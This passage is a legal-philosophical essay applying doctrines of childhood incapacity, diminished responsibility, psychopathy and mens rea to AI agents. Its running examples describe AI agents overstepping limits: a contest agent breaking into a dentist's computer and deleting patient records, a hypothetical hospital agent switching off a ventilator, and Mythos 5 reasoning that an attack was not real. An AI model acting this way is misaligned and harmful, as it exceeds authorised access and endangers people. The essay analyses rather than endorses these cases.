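The law presumes that adults are responsible but children are not. In New South Wales, as the High Court of Australia explained in *RP v The Queen* (2016), no child under 10 can be guilty of an offence. From 10 until 14, a child is presumed incapable of crime, and the prosecution must prove that the child knew the act was morally wrong. The reason is that younger children are not developed enough, intellectually or morally, to appreciate the difference between right and wrong, according to the judgment as quoted in the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Proving the criminal responsibility of children*.

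The defendant in that case was eleven and a half when he committed sexual offences against his younger brother. According to LSJ's *RP v The Queen*, the High Court found that the prosecution had not proved he understood the acts to be seriously wrong, as opposed to naughty, and set aside his convictions. The court also held that the prosecution cannot prove this knowledge just by pointing to the act, "no matter how obviously wrong" it may be, in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Doli Incapax and the Age of Criminal Responsibility in Australia*.

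That principle suits AI agents well. The contest agent's break-in was skilful and obviously wrong, but neither fact shows that the agent knew it was wrong. An investigator would need separate evidence, such as how the agent behaves in new cases where a harmful act is permitted or a harmless one is forbidden.

The presumption about children is harder to apply in full to AI, because it relies on children developing at a similar pace. Nearly all children learn what is seriously wrong by their early teens, so legislatures can use age as a rough substitute for testing each child. AI models don't follow a similar pattern, and a newer model may explain ethics better than an older one but still behave worse.

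Legislatures also differ about what the prosecution must prove. In New South Wales it must prove that the child knew the act was wrong, while in Queensland it must prove that the child had the capacity to know this. A child could have had that capacity and still not have known that a particular act was wrong. *Capacity to know that the act was morally wrong* (Bar News, 2023) describes *BDO v The Queen*, in which the High Court considered the question of capacity.

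### Diminished responsibility in England

Insanity and childhood lead to acquittal, but English law also has a halfway verdict for murder. Scottish judges developed the idea of diminished responsibility in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, to spare some killers the mandatory death sentence, and Parliament adopted it for England in 1957. Section 2 of the *Homicide Act 1957*, which Parliament amended in 2009, reduces murder to manslaughter if the answer to four questions is yes:

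1. Did the defendant have an abnormality of mental functioning?
2. Did it arise from a recognised medical condition?
3. Did it substantially impair his ability to understand the nature of his conduct, to form a rational judgment or to exercise self-control?
4. Did it cause the killing, or contribute significantly to it?

The defence must prove all four on the balance of probabilities. The questions arise only if the killer intended to kill or cause serious injury, since otherwise there is no murder to reduce. The defence therefore accepts that he had this intent and argues that his mind was impaired when he formed it.

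The UK Supreme Court's *R v Golds* (2016) settled what "substantially" means in the third question. Mark Golds had killed his partner after the two of them had argued on and off all day. Two psychiatrists agreed that he had a substantial impairment, but one diagnosed a personality disorder and a psychotic episode, while the other thought he most likely had schizophrenia. The prosecution said he was simply very angry. The jury convicted him of murder, and his lawyers argued on appeal that any impairment that was more than trivial should have been enough.

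The court disagreed, holding that an impairment must be weighty to count as substantial, as in "a substantial meal" or "a substantial salary". It said judges should normally leave the word undefined and let the jury decide whether the impairment was serious enough.

A condition can help cause a killing without substantially impairing the killer. The court gave the example of Robert Brown, who developed an adjustment disorder during a bitter divorce. He dug a grave, hid a hammer in his daughter's bag and beat his wife to death with it. The jury accepted that the disorder had contributed significantly and convicted him of manslaughter. But the trial judge had told them that any impairment more than minimal was enough, so nobody knows whether they thought it was substantial. At sentencing, the judge decided that Brown's responsibility had remained substantial and gave him 24 years.

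Planning does not rule out the defence. A man called Brennan planned a ritual killing, left notes about his intentions, carried it out and reported himself to the police. He had a schizotypal disorder and an unstable personality disorder. A psychiatrist testified that a disordered mind may be just as capable of detailed planning as a rational one, and the Court of Appeal held that manslaughter was the only possible verdict. The Supreme Court agreed that planning may be evidence of self-control but can also be consistent with disordered thinking. An AI agent's skill at planning is likewise poor evidence that its judgment is otherwise sound.

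Before 2009, the jury had to answer one broad question: whether an abnormality had substantially impaired the defendant's "mental responsibility". The Supreme Court noted that this question concerned both the defendant's capacity and his culpability. Under the amended statute, the jury instead considers three particular abilities and then causation.

Juries must choose between murder and manslaughter, but judges can grade responsibility more finely when they pass sentence. Under the draft guideline in the Sentencing Council's *Manslaughter Annex D* (2018), they decide whether the offender's retained responsibility was high, medium or lower. The grade is partly a moral judgment. According to the agenda paper in the Sentencing Council's *Manslaughter* (2018), the Council asked a psychiatrist while preparing the guideline how far psychiatric evidence could establish the grade.

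### Diminished capacity and the Kansas rule

American lawyers use a similar phrase, diminished capacity, for a different argument, in which the defendant offers evidence of mental disorder to show that he lacked the state of mind the crime requires. Suppose a woman pushes her sister down the stairs during an episode of severe confusion, and her sister dies. If the charge is murder with intent to kill, she could use a psychiatrist's evidence to deny that intent. If she succeeds, she is not guilty of that crime, though she may be guilty of a lesser one. In England, a plea of diminished responsibility would concede the intent and ask for a partial excuse.

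An American state need not allow such evidence. In an earlier case, *Clark v. Arizona*, the US Supreme Court upheld the trial court's refusal to hear psychiatric testimony about whether the defendant had the required state of mind. Kansas, by contrast, lets defendants use mental illness to deny intent but does not otherwise accept it as a defence.

James Kahler shot his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two daughters. He argued that the Constitution required Kansas to acquit anyone whose illness prevented him from telling right from wrong. In 2020 the Supreme Court rejected his argument six to three, so a state may convict a killer who meant to kill, even if illness left him unable to see that killing was wrong. No court found that Kahler himself was unable to see this. At trial he tried to show that depression had prevented him from forming the intent to kill, but the jury did not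 believe him.

In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer illustrated the consequences with two men who each shoot a person because of mental illness. The first thinks he is shooting a dog, and the second thinks a dog ordered him to shoot. The traditional insanity defence covers both, but Kansas can convict the second man because he intended to kill a human being.

The two sides also disagreed about what the thirteenth-century jurist Henry de Bracton meant when he likened a madman to a brute animal. Kagan took him to mean that madmen, like animals, could not form an intention to injure. Breyer replied that a lion intends to kill its prey and still commits no crime, so Bracton must have meant that madmen and animals lack moral judgment. Breyer's point about lions is surely right, but he may have misread Bracton, who also wrote that will and purpose are what mark a misdeed.

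In *Kahler*, the court decided only what the Constitution lets states do, so the case gives limited support for convicting an amoral machine that can form an intent. Kagan also emphasised that a Kansas defendant can raise his inability to tell right from wrong at sentencing, and that a judge may send him to a mental health facility instead of prison. Kansas therefore treats moral capacity as relevant, but considers it only after the verdict.

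The idea behind diminished capacity would be easier to apply to AI agents than the English defence, because it does not require the defendant to be ill. Any evidence that the defendant lacked the required state of mind is relevant. In a 1970 passage quoted in *An End to Insanity*, Joel Feinberg similarly proposed that mental illness should not excuse anyone by itself, and should only be a sign of some ordinary excuse such as ignorance or compulsion. Feinberg had lingering doubts about this as a rule for people, but applying it to AI agents would avoid the need to define illness in a machine.

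### Psychopathy

Among humans, psychopaths come closest to being capable agents without moral feeling. Psychiatrists and psychologists usually identify them by scoring a checklist of 20 traits from an interview and the person's records. The traits include superficial charm, lying, manipulation, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse or empathy. Psychopaths are not deluded. They generally know what they are doing, and some plan well.

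Suppose a man empties his grandmother's bank account and intercepts the bank's letters so that she won't find out. He knows that the money is hers and that losing it will upset her. Philosophers who take the exempting view think he still isn't to blame, because he knows only as a fact that she will be upset and can't see her distress as a reason to leave the money alone. They think blaming him for ignoring a reason he can't recognise would be as unfair as blaming a colour-blind man for missing a red signal.

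On the mitigating view, the man is at least partly responsible. He understands the facts, no irresistible urge drives him, and hiding the letters shows he knows how others will judge him. Some philosophers go further and hold him fully responsible. Nerantzi (2025), in *All AIs are Psychopaths*, traces their argument to T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon argued that a person who cannot see why my injury should count against his action still judges that it does not count, and that I can object to this judgment because his conduct expresses it.

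The exempting view is stronger if the man cannot recognise moral reasons, but the evidence for this is weaker than people often suppose. Much of it comes from studies that ask people about stories in which a child breaks a rule. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would not be. A person who draws this distinction seems to understand that some wrongs depend on harm and others only on convention. In studies by the psychologist James Blair and his colleagues, psychopaths did not properly distinguish the two kinds of wrong. According to Nerantzi, some said that it was wrong to hit a child because "It's not socially acceptable".

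Nerantzi concludes that psychopaths treat every wrong as a breach of convention. But Blair's first study, in 1995, compared only ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, and the psychopaths made the opposite mistake, saying that breaches of convention would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected they were trying to appear reformed. In a 2012 study of 109 prisoners, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl reduced the incentive to do this by telling the prisoners in advance how many of the acts they had to sort were moral wrongs. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, though some individual traits did.

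Even the later study shows only that psychopaths can often classify moral wrongs, which is different from caring about them. Research on empathy suggests how the two may differ. People with more psychopathic traits tend to share other people's feelings less, although they may be good at working out what those feelings are.

The law usually refuses psychopaths a full defence. They know what they are doing and generally know that it is illegal, and Kagan notes that many US states follow the Model Penal Code in barring them from pleading insanity. England allows them to plead diminished responsibility, a partial defence. In 1960 the Court of Criminal Appeal decided the case of Patrick Byrne, a sexual psychopath who had strangled a young woman and mutilated her body. His lawyers argued that he could not resist his impulses. The court held that this could count as an abnormality of mind and that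 the evidence clearly established diminished responsibility. Scottish courts excluded psychopathic personality disorder from the defence until legislation in 2010 ended the exclusion.

Byrne's defence rested on his lack of control. A cold psychopath who sees no reason to stop would find it harder to show that any of the three abilities in the English statute was impaired, because he understands his conduct, reasons well about how to get what he wants and can wait.

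### Are AI agents like psychopaths?

Newspapers often compare AI agents to psychopaths, and Nerantzi asks what would follow if the comparison were sound. She focuses on what psychologists call subclinical psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not erratic, and who often do well at work. On her account, both they and AI agents lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both are good at finding ways to achieve their goals.

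She quotes a real psychopath, Jack Henry Abbott, who wrote from prison that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". This sounds a lot like a language model. But Abbott was reporting on his own life, while a model that wrote the same sentence might only be imitating people like him.

Nerantzi acknowledges that psychopaths and AI systems differ. Psychopaths are conscious, can suffer and can reconsider their goals, whereas she finds too little evidence that AI systems are conscious or can suffer, and she thinks they only select means to goals people have given them. Their deficits in moral emotion also have different causes. Psychopaths can feel in general but have a disorder that affects their moral emotions, while she attributes the AI agent's lack of moral emotions to an inability to feel at all.

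She thinks the comparison can teach us about both psychopaths and AI agents. If we refuse to hold AI agents responsible because they lack moral emotions, consistency gives us a reason to excuse psychopaths too. If the law is right to convict psychopaths, then a lack of moral emotions cannot by itself justify exempting AI agents.

The argument for excusing psychopaths is the weaker of the two. People who exempt AI agents usually cite several properties the agents lack, including consciousness, the capacity to suffer and control over their own goals. Psychopaths have all of these, so someone can consistently exempt AI agents and convict psychopaths. Nerantzi also cites evidence that psychopaths tolerate more pain than other people, but tolerating more pain is very different from being unable to feel it.

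The argument from psychopaths to AI agents is sound within limits, and Nerantzi does not overstate it. It removes only one of the obstacles to holding AI agents responsible, and it assumes that the law treats psychopaths correctly. Legislatures may bar psychopaths from the insanity defence because they fear dangerous people going free or distrust a diagnosis based largely on bad behaviour. Neither reason shows that psychopaths deserve full blame.

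A more basic difficulty is that Nerantzi takes her picture of an AI agent from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a rational agent chooses whatever will best achieve its goal. Many recent agents are less consistent than this. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly obeyed a notice on a company's website to leave the site alone, although this made its task harder. Mythos 5 wrote that a real attack would be unacceptable, and then argued badly that the attack was not real. A calculating psychopath would not need to persuade himself of that. These agents did harm, but they did not act purely by calculation, and it is hard to say whether moral considerations influenced them slightly or they were only following patterns in human writing.

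### The English test applied to an AI agent

Diminished responsibility applies only to killings, so the contest agent could not plead it. Suppose instead that a hospital tells an AI agent to free beds in intensive care. The agent notes that one patient would die within minutes without his ventilator, switches it off and reports a free bed. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that a court would treat the agent as a person and find that it intended to kill.

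The court would first have to decide whether the agent's mental functioning was abnormal, and there is no obvious standard for comparison. Compared with a human adult, the agent is abnormal in nearly every way, including ways that have nothing to do with the death. If the standard is other copies of the same model, the agent is normal if they would all have switched off the ventilator too. The developer's specification is no better as a standard, because an agent might meet it perfectly and still kill someone.

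It may make more sense to compare the agent with itself in other circumstances. Anthropic's researchers did something like this with fresh copies of Mythos 5, which recognised signs of a real system far more often than the original run had. One could reasonably say that something had distorted the original run's judgment, but ordinary anger also distorts people's judgment and does not reduce murder to manslaughter.

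English law uses the second question, about a recognised medical condition, to separate disorder from ordinary anger, but software has no such conditions. *Definitions of "Insanity"* points out that American courts rarely define "mental disease or defect", so that phrase might be easier to extend to software. Engineers could perhaps draw up a list of recognised faults, such as a corrupted update, if people independent of the developers decided what went on it. Each fault would also need some sign other than the harm itself, or the defence would be circular.

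Even a good list would not cover the main worry about AI agents, which is that their training may never have given them any moral understanding. When Parliament amended the defence in 2009, it left out a Law Commission proposal to include developmental immaturity alongside recognised medical conditions, so a killer who is only immature does not qualify. By the same reasoning, a model would not qualify if it had developed exactly as its training led it to and had never learned to care whether patients live.

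The third question, about impaired abilities, gives a perverse result. The hospital agent understood that the patient would die, reasoned efficiently about how to free a bed, and kept to its plan. If "rational judgment" means finding good means to an end, none of its abilities was impaired and it is guilty of murder. A model whose reasoning had broken down would have a better defence, even though the hospital agent's moral capacity is more in doubt because it plans perfectly and its only goal is to free beds.

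A court could avoid this by deciding that any judgment that gives a patient's life no weight is irrational. But it would then need to know how much moral sense a normal agent of this kind has, which would return it to the first question.

The fourth question, about causation, transfers best to AI. If engineers thought a corrupted update was to blame, they could simulate the same situation 100 times with the update and 100 times without it. If the agent switched off the ventilator in 80 of the runs with the update and 10 of the runs without it, the update probably made a large difference. A psychiatrist cannot rerun a killing to see whether the person would have done it without depression. The simulations would still show only a tendency, not what happened that day. And as the Brown case shows, a fault can be a significant cause without being a substantial impairment.

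The trial would also be harder. In *Golds*, jurors could weigh the testimony of psychiatrists, who belong to an established profession, against their own experience of angry people. The people who know most about a model's inner workings often work for its developer, and they do not always agree about what it means for a model to believe something. Jurors have little relevant experience, so their common sense, which the UK Supreme Court relies on to judge whether an impairment is substantial, may be of little use.

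The verdict also matters less for a model than for a human. In *State v. Johnson*, an American insanity case, the court repeated the view that an insanity test is meant to separate offenders who belong in a punitive system from those who need medical custody. An English judge who sentences a killer with diminished responsibility may likewise have to choose between prison and a hospital order. A model can't be sent to either prison or hospital. Its developer would retrain, restrict or withdraw it, and would probably do the same thing whether the verdict was murder or manslaughter.

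### What is worth keeping

The English defence as a whole does not fit AI agents, but it divides up the problem in a useful way. A court or regulator could ask which abilities an agent has in general, which of them failed on this occasion and whether the failure contributed to the harm. Investigators could make progress on each question without first deciding whether the agent is "responsible". The Australian rule about children adds a safeguard by requiring evidence, apart from the act itself, that the child knew the act was morally wrong.

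The law's practice of grading blame is also worth keeping for AI. Kagan observed that a jury at trial must make an all-or-nothing choice, while the sentencer can make a more nuanced judgment of blame. An assessor could similarly report that an AI agent was good at predicting consequences but careless about permission, and that nobody could tell whether it understood why permission mattered. This would be more informative than a single grade, which courts find hard to assign even to human offenders. Gledhill (2026) reports in *R v Barry Donnelly* that the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal had to consider in 2025 how judges should assess the responsibility an offender retains.

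However, uncertainty about an agent's mind is not the same as diminished responsibility. The English defence is for people who clearly have some responsibility, but less than usual, whereas we may not know whether an AI agent has any. A 25 per cent chance that an agent is fully responsible does not make it a quarter responsible, just as a 25 per cent chance that a suspect committed a burglary does not make the suspect a quarter guilty.

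Section 2(4) of the *Homicide Act 1957* carries over to AI with hardly any change. It says that one killer's diminished responsibility does not affect whether the killing was murder for anyone else who took part. If a healthy man persuades his severely ill brother to kill a neighbour, the brother may be guilty only of manslaughter while the man who persuaded him is guilty of murder. Similarly, a court that exempted the hospital's agent would still have to decide what the hospital and the developer had done wrong.

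## Can intent, knowledge or recklessness be found in a machine?

A court trying the hospital's agent for murder would have to find that the agent intended to kill before considering diminished responsibility. To find intent, the court would need a definition of intent that can apply to software and a way to prove that the agent met it. Lesser crimes require a less serious form of mens rea (guilty mind), which raises the same problem.

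### The four levels

Section 2.02 of the American *Model Penal Code* sets out four levels of mens rea. The table applies them to the loss of the dentist's records.

| Level | What the prosecution must prove about a result | What the contest agent would have to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result was the defendant's "conscious object" | Broken in to destroy the records |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware that the result was practically certain | Wanted only disk space, but realised that deleting the folder would destroy the records |
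| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave | Noticed that the folder might hold someone's records, and deleted it anyway |
| Negligence | The defendant should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care | Never considered what was in the folder |

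The levels also apply to circumstances, such as whether the computer belonged to someone else. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it is false. If a statute names no level, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. Scott England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews the law of twenty-five states whose provisions the Code influenced. For example, the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* uses the same four terms.

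*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains that English law divides the higher levels a little differently. Direct intent means aiming at a result, however unlikely it is. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Oblique intent covers side effects that the defendant knows are virtually certain. A man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but a jury can still find that he intended their deaths.

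The Code defines an act as a bodily movement, which would exclude a language model if taken literally. A legislature could change that definition with a one-line amendment. It would be harder to decide how to apply phrases such as "conscious object" and "consciously disregards".

### How juries decide what someone was thinking

In *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, the trial judge reminded the jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. They had to work it out from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords went further and held that a defendant intends whatever a reasonable person would foresee as the natural consequence of his act. This rule made intent easier to prove but blurred the line between murder and manslaughter, and it did not last.

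We therefore cannot conclude that an AI agent has no intentions just because we cannot look into its mind. But jurors who infer intent from conduct rely on knowing what people are like. If a burglar wipes the recording from a security camera before he leaves, jurors will conclude that he knew he shouldn't be there, because they can't think of another reason to do it. If the contest agent deleted the record of its visit to the dentist's computer, the same inference would be much weaker. Accounts of computer break-ins usually include this step, and a model that learned from them might take it only because it normally comes next.

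People's abilities also come in familiar combinations. If a man knows how to break into a computer, we can safely assume he also knows that a folder called "patients" belongs to somebody. A language model may be very good at breaking in but unreliable at recognizing that the folder belongs to somebody, so its skill is poor evidence of what else it noticed.

Ashton sees a compensating advantage in being able to look inside an algorithm, because whether it predicted a particular result is then presumably an observable fact. This is true of a program that stores its predictions as labelled numbers, but researchers who read a language model's activations have so far found only hints. Rerunning the agent is more useful, and it does not require an investigator to assume that the agent resembles a person. Reruns can therefore partly replace the likeness that jurors rely on when the question is about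 functional states, but not when "aware" means something felt.

### A definition that can be tested

Reruns can establish intent only if someone defines it precisely. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) assumes that an agent assigns each outcome a probability and a value, then chooses the action with the highest expected value. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good as the one it chose, had the same outcome been guaranteed under that other action.

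Suppose the contest prize is worth 10 points to the agent. Breaking into the dentist's computer is certain to win it, but carries a one in five chance of a penalty worth 10 points, so breaking in is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points in expectation. Stopping is worth 0. We can now change one thing at a time:

- If the prize came anyway, stopping would be worth 10, which is better than 8. The agent would have no reason to break in, so it intended to win the prize.
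- If the dentist's data disappeared anyway, stopping would still be worth 0. The agent would still break in, so the deletion was a side effect.

In symbols, an agent that does *a* intends the outcome *O* if E[U(*a*)] ≤ E[U(*a′*, with *O* fixed)]. The left side is the expected value of *a*, and the right side is the expected value of an alternative, *a′*, when *O* turns out as it would have under *a*. The inequality holds for the prize (8 ≤ 10) but not for the deletion (8 ≤ 0).

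Under the test, an agent also intends the means to its goal. If the agent had enough computing power anyway, it could stop and still win, so it intended to get the computing power too. English courts treat means the same way. Ashton cites the case of a man who bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. He was guilty because he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

The full definitions are more complicated because an agent can have several reasons to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb that will kill two people, and each death is worth 50 points to him. If either victim were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. The full definitions therefore use the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were all going to happen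 anyway. For Louis, that set contains both deaths.

Ward and colleagues also correct Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of which outcome an agent intends. They imagine an app that chooses videos to keep people watching. The best possible result for the app is that a user falls asleep with it running, but nothing the app does can bring this about. The earlier definition implies that the app intends only the watching that happens when users fall asleep. Under the corrected definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

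### Where the definitions give different answers

Whether the contest agent intended to delete the folder depends on which alternative we compare with what it did. It deleted the folder to make room for its work. Compared with stopping altogether, the deletion was a side effect. But the agent could also have broken in and left the folder alone, in which case it would have run out of space and lost. If the folder had vanished by itself, breaking in without deleting anything would also have been worth 8, so by this comparison the agent did intend the deletion. The dentist's lawyer would prefer this comparison, and the developer's lawyer the first.

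Whether an agent intended a harm also depends on how finely we divide up what happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it. If we treat the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If we treat them as one event, the person intends his death. Similarly, we could say that the contest agent intended to free disk space but not to destroy medical records. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on how events are modelled. This difficulty arises in human trials too, but jurors usually agree about what a normal person would regard as a single event.

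A more basic problem is that the definitions take the agent's beliefs and values as given, when these are what the investigator is trying to find out. Ward and colleagues offer a version based only on behaviour, in which a system intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed in the real world. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the system would do the best thing for itself in every altered situation and changes course only when it gains by doing so, but few real systems are so consistent.

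They tried this version on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered his question about aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance, which seems right.

In another exchange, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, but a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The test needs a change that guarantees the outcome and affects nothing else. This is hard with a language model, because the usual way to change its circumstances is to write something to it,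 and it may respond to the wording.

Ward and colleagues also concede that their behavioural definition could apply to any system that adapts when its surroundings change. In this broad sense, dogs can have intentions, and machines probably can too.

### Side effects

Ashton expects algorithms to cause more harm as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue a goal single-mindedly and lack common sense. A definition of intent that covered only aims would excuse the contest agent too easily. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) therefore adds oblique intent to two existing formal accounts, without requiring anyone to know what the agent values.

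Under a formulation from the Law Commission, which proposes reforms to English law, a person obliquely intends a result when he knows that it would occur in the ordinary course of events if he succeeded in his main purpose. Suppose the contest agent had only a 30 per cent chance of guessing the password. The chance that the folder would disappear was then about 30 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent if the plan worked. The higher figure is the relevant one under this formulation, so the agent would have obliquely intended to delete the folder. Whether it obliquely intended to destroy patient records depends on whether it knew what the folder contained.

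Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure an agent's blameworthiness for an outcome without asking whether the agent intended it. They take the probability of the outcome given what the agent did and subtract its probability given the best alternative. If the break-in made the loss of the records 90 per cent likely, and an old disk had a 10 per cent chance of losing them anyway, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. They reduce the figure if the alternative would have required a large sacrifice, so a man who could have saved a stranger only by dying himself gets little blame.

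The measure can use probabilities other than the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a lazy doctor may not know about a side effect because he hasn't read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think we should judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warnings. This brings the measure close to a test for negligence and makes it easier to apply to a machine, since investigators can estimate how dangerous an action was without knowing what the machine expected.

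### Agents without intentions

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts rely on such external standards more generally. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. They worry that a company could escape any law that depends on intent by giving the work to a program. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot falsely accuses her of a crime, there may be no speaker with either state of mind.

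Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards. A court could presume that an AI system intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also ignore intention and require reasonable care, or even impose strict liability. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the system would be responsible for any failure.

The presumption of intent is much like the rule in *DPP v Smith*, under which a court could find that a defendant intended a result he had not foreseen. That is less objectionable when the defendant is a machine, which nobody will send to prison. But it would be wrong to pass the presumed intention on to a human being, for example by convicting the software firm's directors of intending to destroy medical records because their program was presumed to intend it. The presumption is easier to defend in a claim for damages.

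A duty of reasonable care avoids this unfairness, but it cannot replace intention everywhere. Ashton describes offences in which the intention makes the conduct wrong. Traders on a stock exchange may lawfully place orders and later cancel them, but placing an order with the intention of cancelling it, so as to mislead other traders, is an offence called spoofing. If a trading program places an order and cancels it a second later, a court that ignores why the program did so will have trouble telling the offence from ordinary trading.

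### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also want to hold humans accountable, but by examining the system. They argue that an AI system cannot have mens rea because it is not sentient. Courts would instead use three of its observable features as proxies: goal-directedness for intent, predictive processing for foresight, and safety architecture for care. They call this a permeable legal fiction because the court looks through the system to the people who made choices about it.

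In the contest case, a court would begin with what the developer had built the agent to pursue. Training that rewarded the agent for taking over strangers' computers would be strong evidence that the developer intended intrusions. Training that rewarded it for winning by any means would suggest recklessness or negligence.

The court would then ask what the system could predict. If the log contained a warning that the folder probably belonged to someone, the developer could hardly call the loss unforeseeable. A drug company would have the same difficulty with a side effect that its own trials had revealed.

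Mukherjee and Chang use Judge Learned Hand's formula to assess the agent's safeguards. Under the formula, a developer should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a feature that stops the agent from entering outside computers costs £20,000 and would prevent a 2 per cent chance of a £3 million loss. The expected loss is £60,000, so the developer should have paid for the feature.

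The proxy for intent is the weakest of the three, because a system does not always learn to pursue what its developers reward. Ward and colleagues describe a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the far end of the level during training, and the program learned to go there. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it. A court that looked only at the reward would wrongly conclude that the program was trying to get the coin. The court would also have no better guide than the reward to what the developer had wanted the program to do in the new situation.

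This proxy for foresight may favour claimants too much. Mukherjee and Chang count knowledge contained in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every known danger. If developers must foresee everything such a model could in principle predict, foreseeability will no longer separate careless developers from unlucky ones. Warnings the system produced at the time are much better evidence of foresight.

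Developers might respond by building systems that record fewer warnings. Mukherjee and Chang offer a reasonable answer, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that missed a storm warning because their owners had not fitted radios. The court held that the tugs should have had radios even if other tug owners did not fit them. It could likewise be negligent to leave out a warning system that any careful developer would include.

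### Scoring intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system behaves like something with intentions. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives it between 0 and 4 points for each of five features:

- purpose, or pursuing a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting actions without a prompt
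- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan despite interruptions
- coherence, or choosing steps that fit the plan

The average determines the system's level, from 0 to 4. A score of at least 3.0 but below 3.6 puts it at level 3, and a score of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision. It scores about 3.0, so they suggest that a lawyer should have to approve important clauses. They also emphasise that developers partly control a system's level, because they choose how much memory, planning and freedom to use tools it has.

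The paper presents the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and acknowledges that scorers may disagree and that a system could behave differently while being assessed. Averaging the scores is also a problem, because a system that scores 0 for foresight and the maximum for the other four qualities averages 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 and reaches level 3, even though foresight matters most in deciding whether it knew what would happen.

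Chiappetta and Mahari also suggest that developers could limit a system's planning to reduce its foresight. That would lower the system's score, but might also make the system more dangerous, because it would be worse at anticipating accidents.

The score describes what a system is generally like, so it cannot establish what the contest agent intended when it deleted the folder. It could still help a regulator decide which systems need close supervision before anything goes wrong. Releasing a system with a very high score and almost no oversight could be evidence that the developer was careless.

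### Adding up what a company knows

Courts already attribute knowledge to companies, which have no minds. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The appeals court approved the doctrine of collective knowledge, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees and that a company's knowledge is the sum of what those employees know. If one cashier knows about the withdrawals and another employee knows that the law requires a report, the doctrine treats the bank as knowing both, even if the two employees never speak.

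Mukherjee and Chang treat this doctrine as a precedent for finding intent in the way a system operates. The doctrine shows that judges can find knowledge even when no one person knew everything. But some employee knew each piece of what the bank knew, whereas nobody may know about a warning in the contest agent's log. A court would have to decide whether an unread log counts as part of what the firm knows.

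Different people's knowledge is also easier to combine than their intentions. If one employee writes a false statement by mistake and another sends it to investors without knowing it is false, the investors may be misled, but it does not follow that the company intended to deceive them.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal looked instead at what one programmer knew. B2C2 traded by program on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. When a fault cut the exchange off from market data, Quoine's software had only B2C2's orders to work from. It treated B2C2's price as the market rate and closed other traders' positions at about 250 times the actual rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price nine months earlier so that B2C2's program could operate safely if market data disappeared. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew, or should have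 known, that the other side had made a mistake.

Nobody at B2C2 was thinking about the trades when they happened. The court reasoned that the programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so it looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote them. As Ashton explains, the court asked whether he had known that anyone who accepted his price could only be doing so by mistake. Quoine could not prove that he had, and the trades stood. Lord Mance dissented, writing that the law must adapt to algorithms and AI to produce the results that "reason and justice would lead one to expect".

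According to Ashton, one commentator thinks the court's reasoning would not cover a program that learns its own behaviour. That is surely right, but what matters is whether a person chose the harmful act, more than whether the program is deterministic. Engineers can often make a language model give the same output for the same input, but this would not mean that any of them had thought about the dentist's computer. In *Quoine*, a person chose the price that caused the trouble, whereas nobody chose the break-in, so a court looking for the programmer's knowledge of it would find none.

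### Mythos 5 at each level

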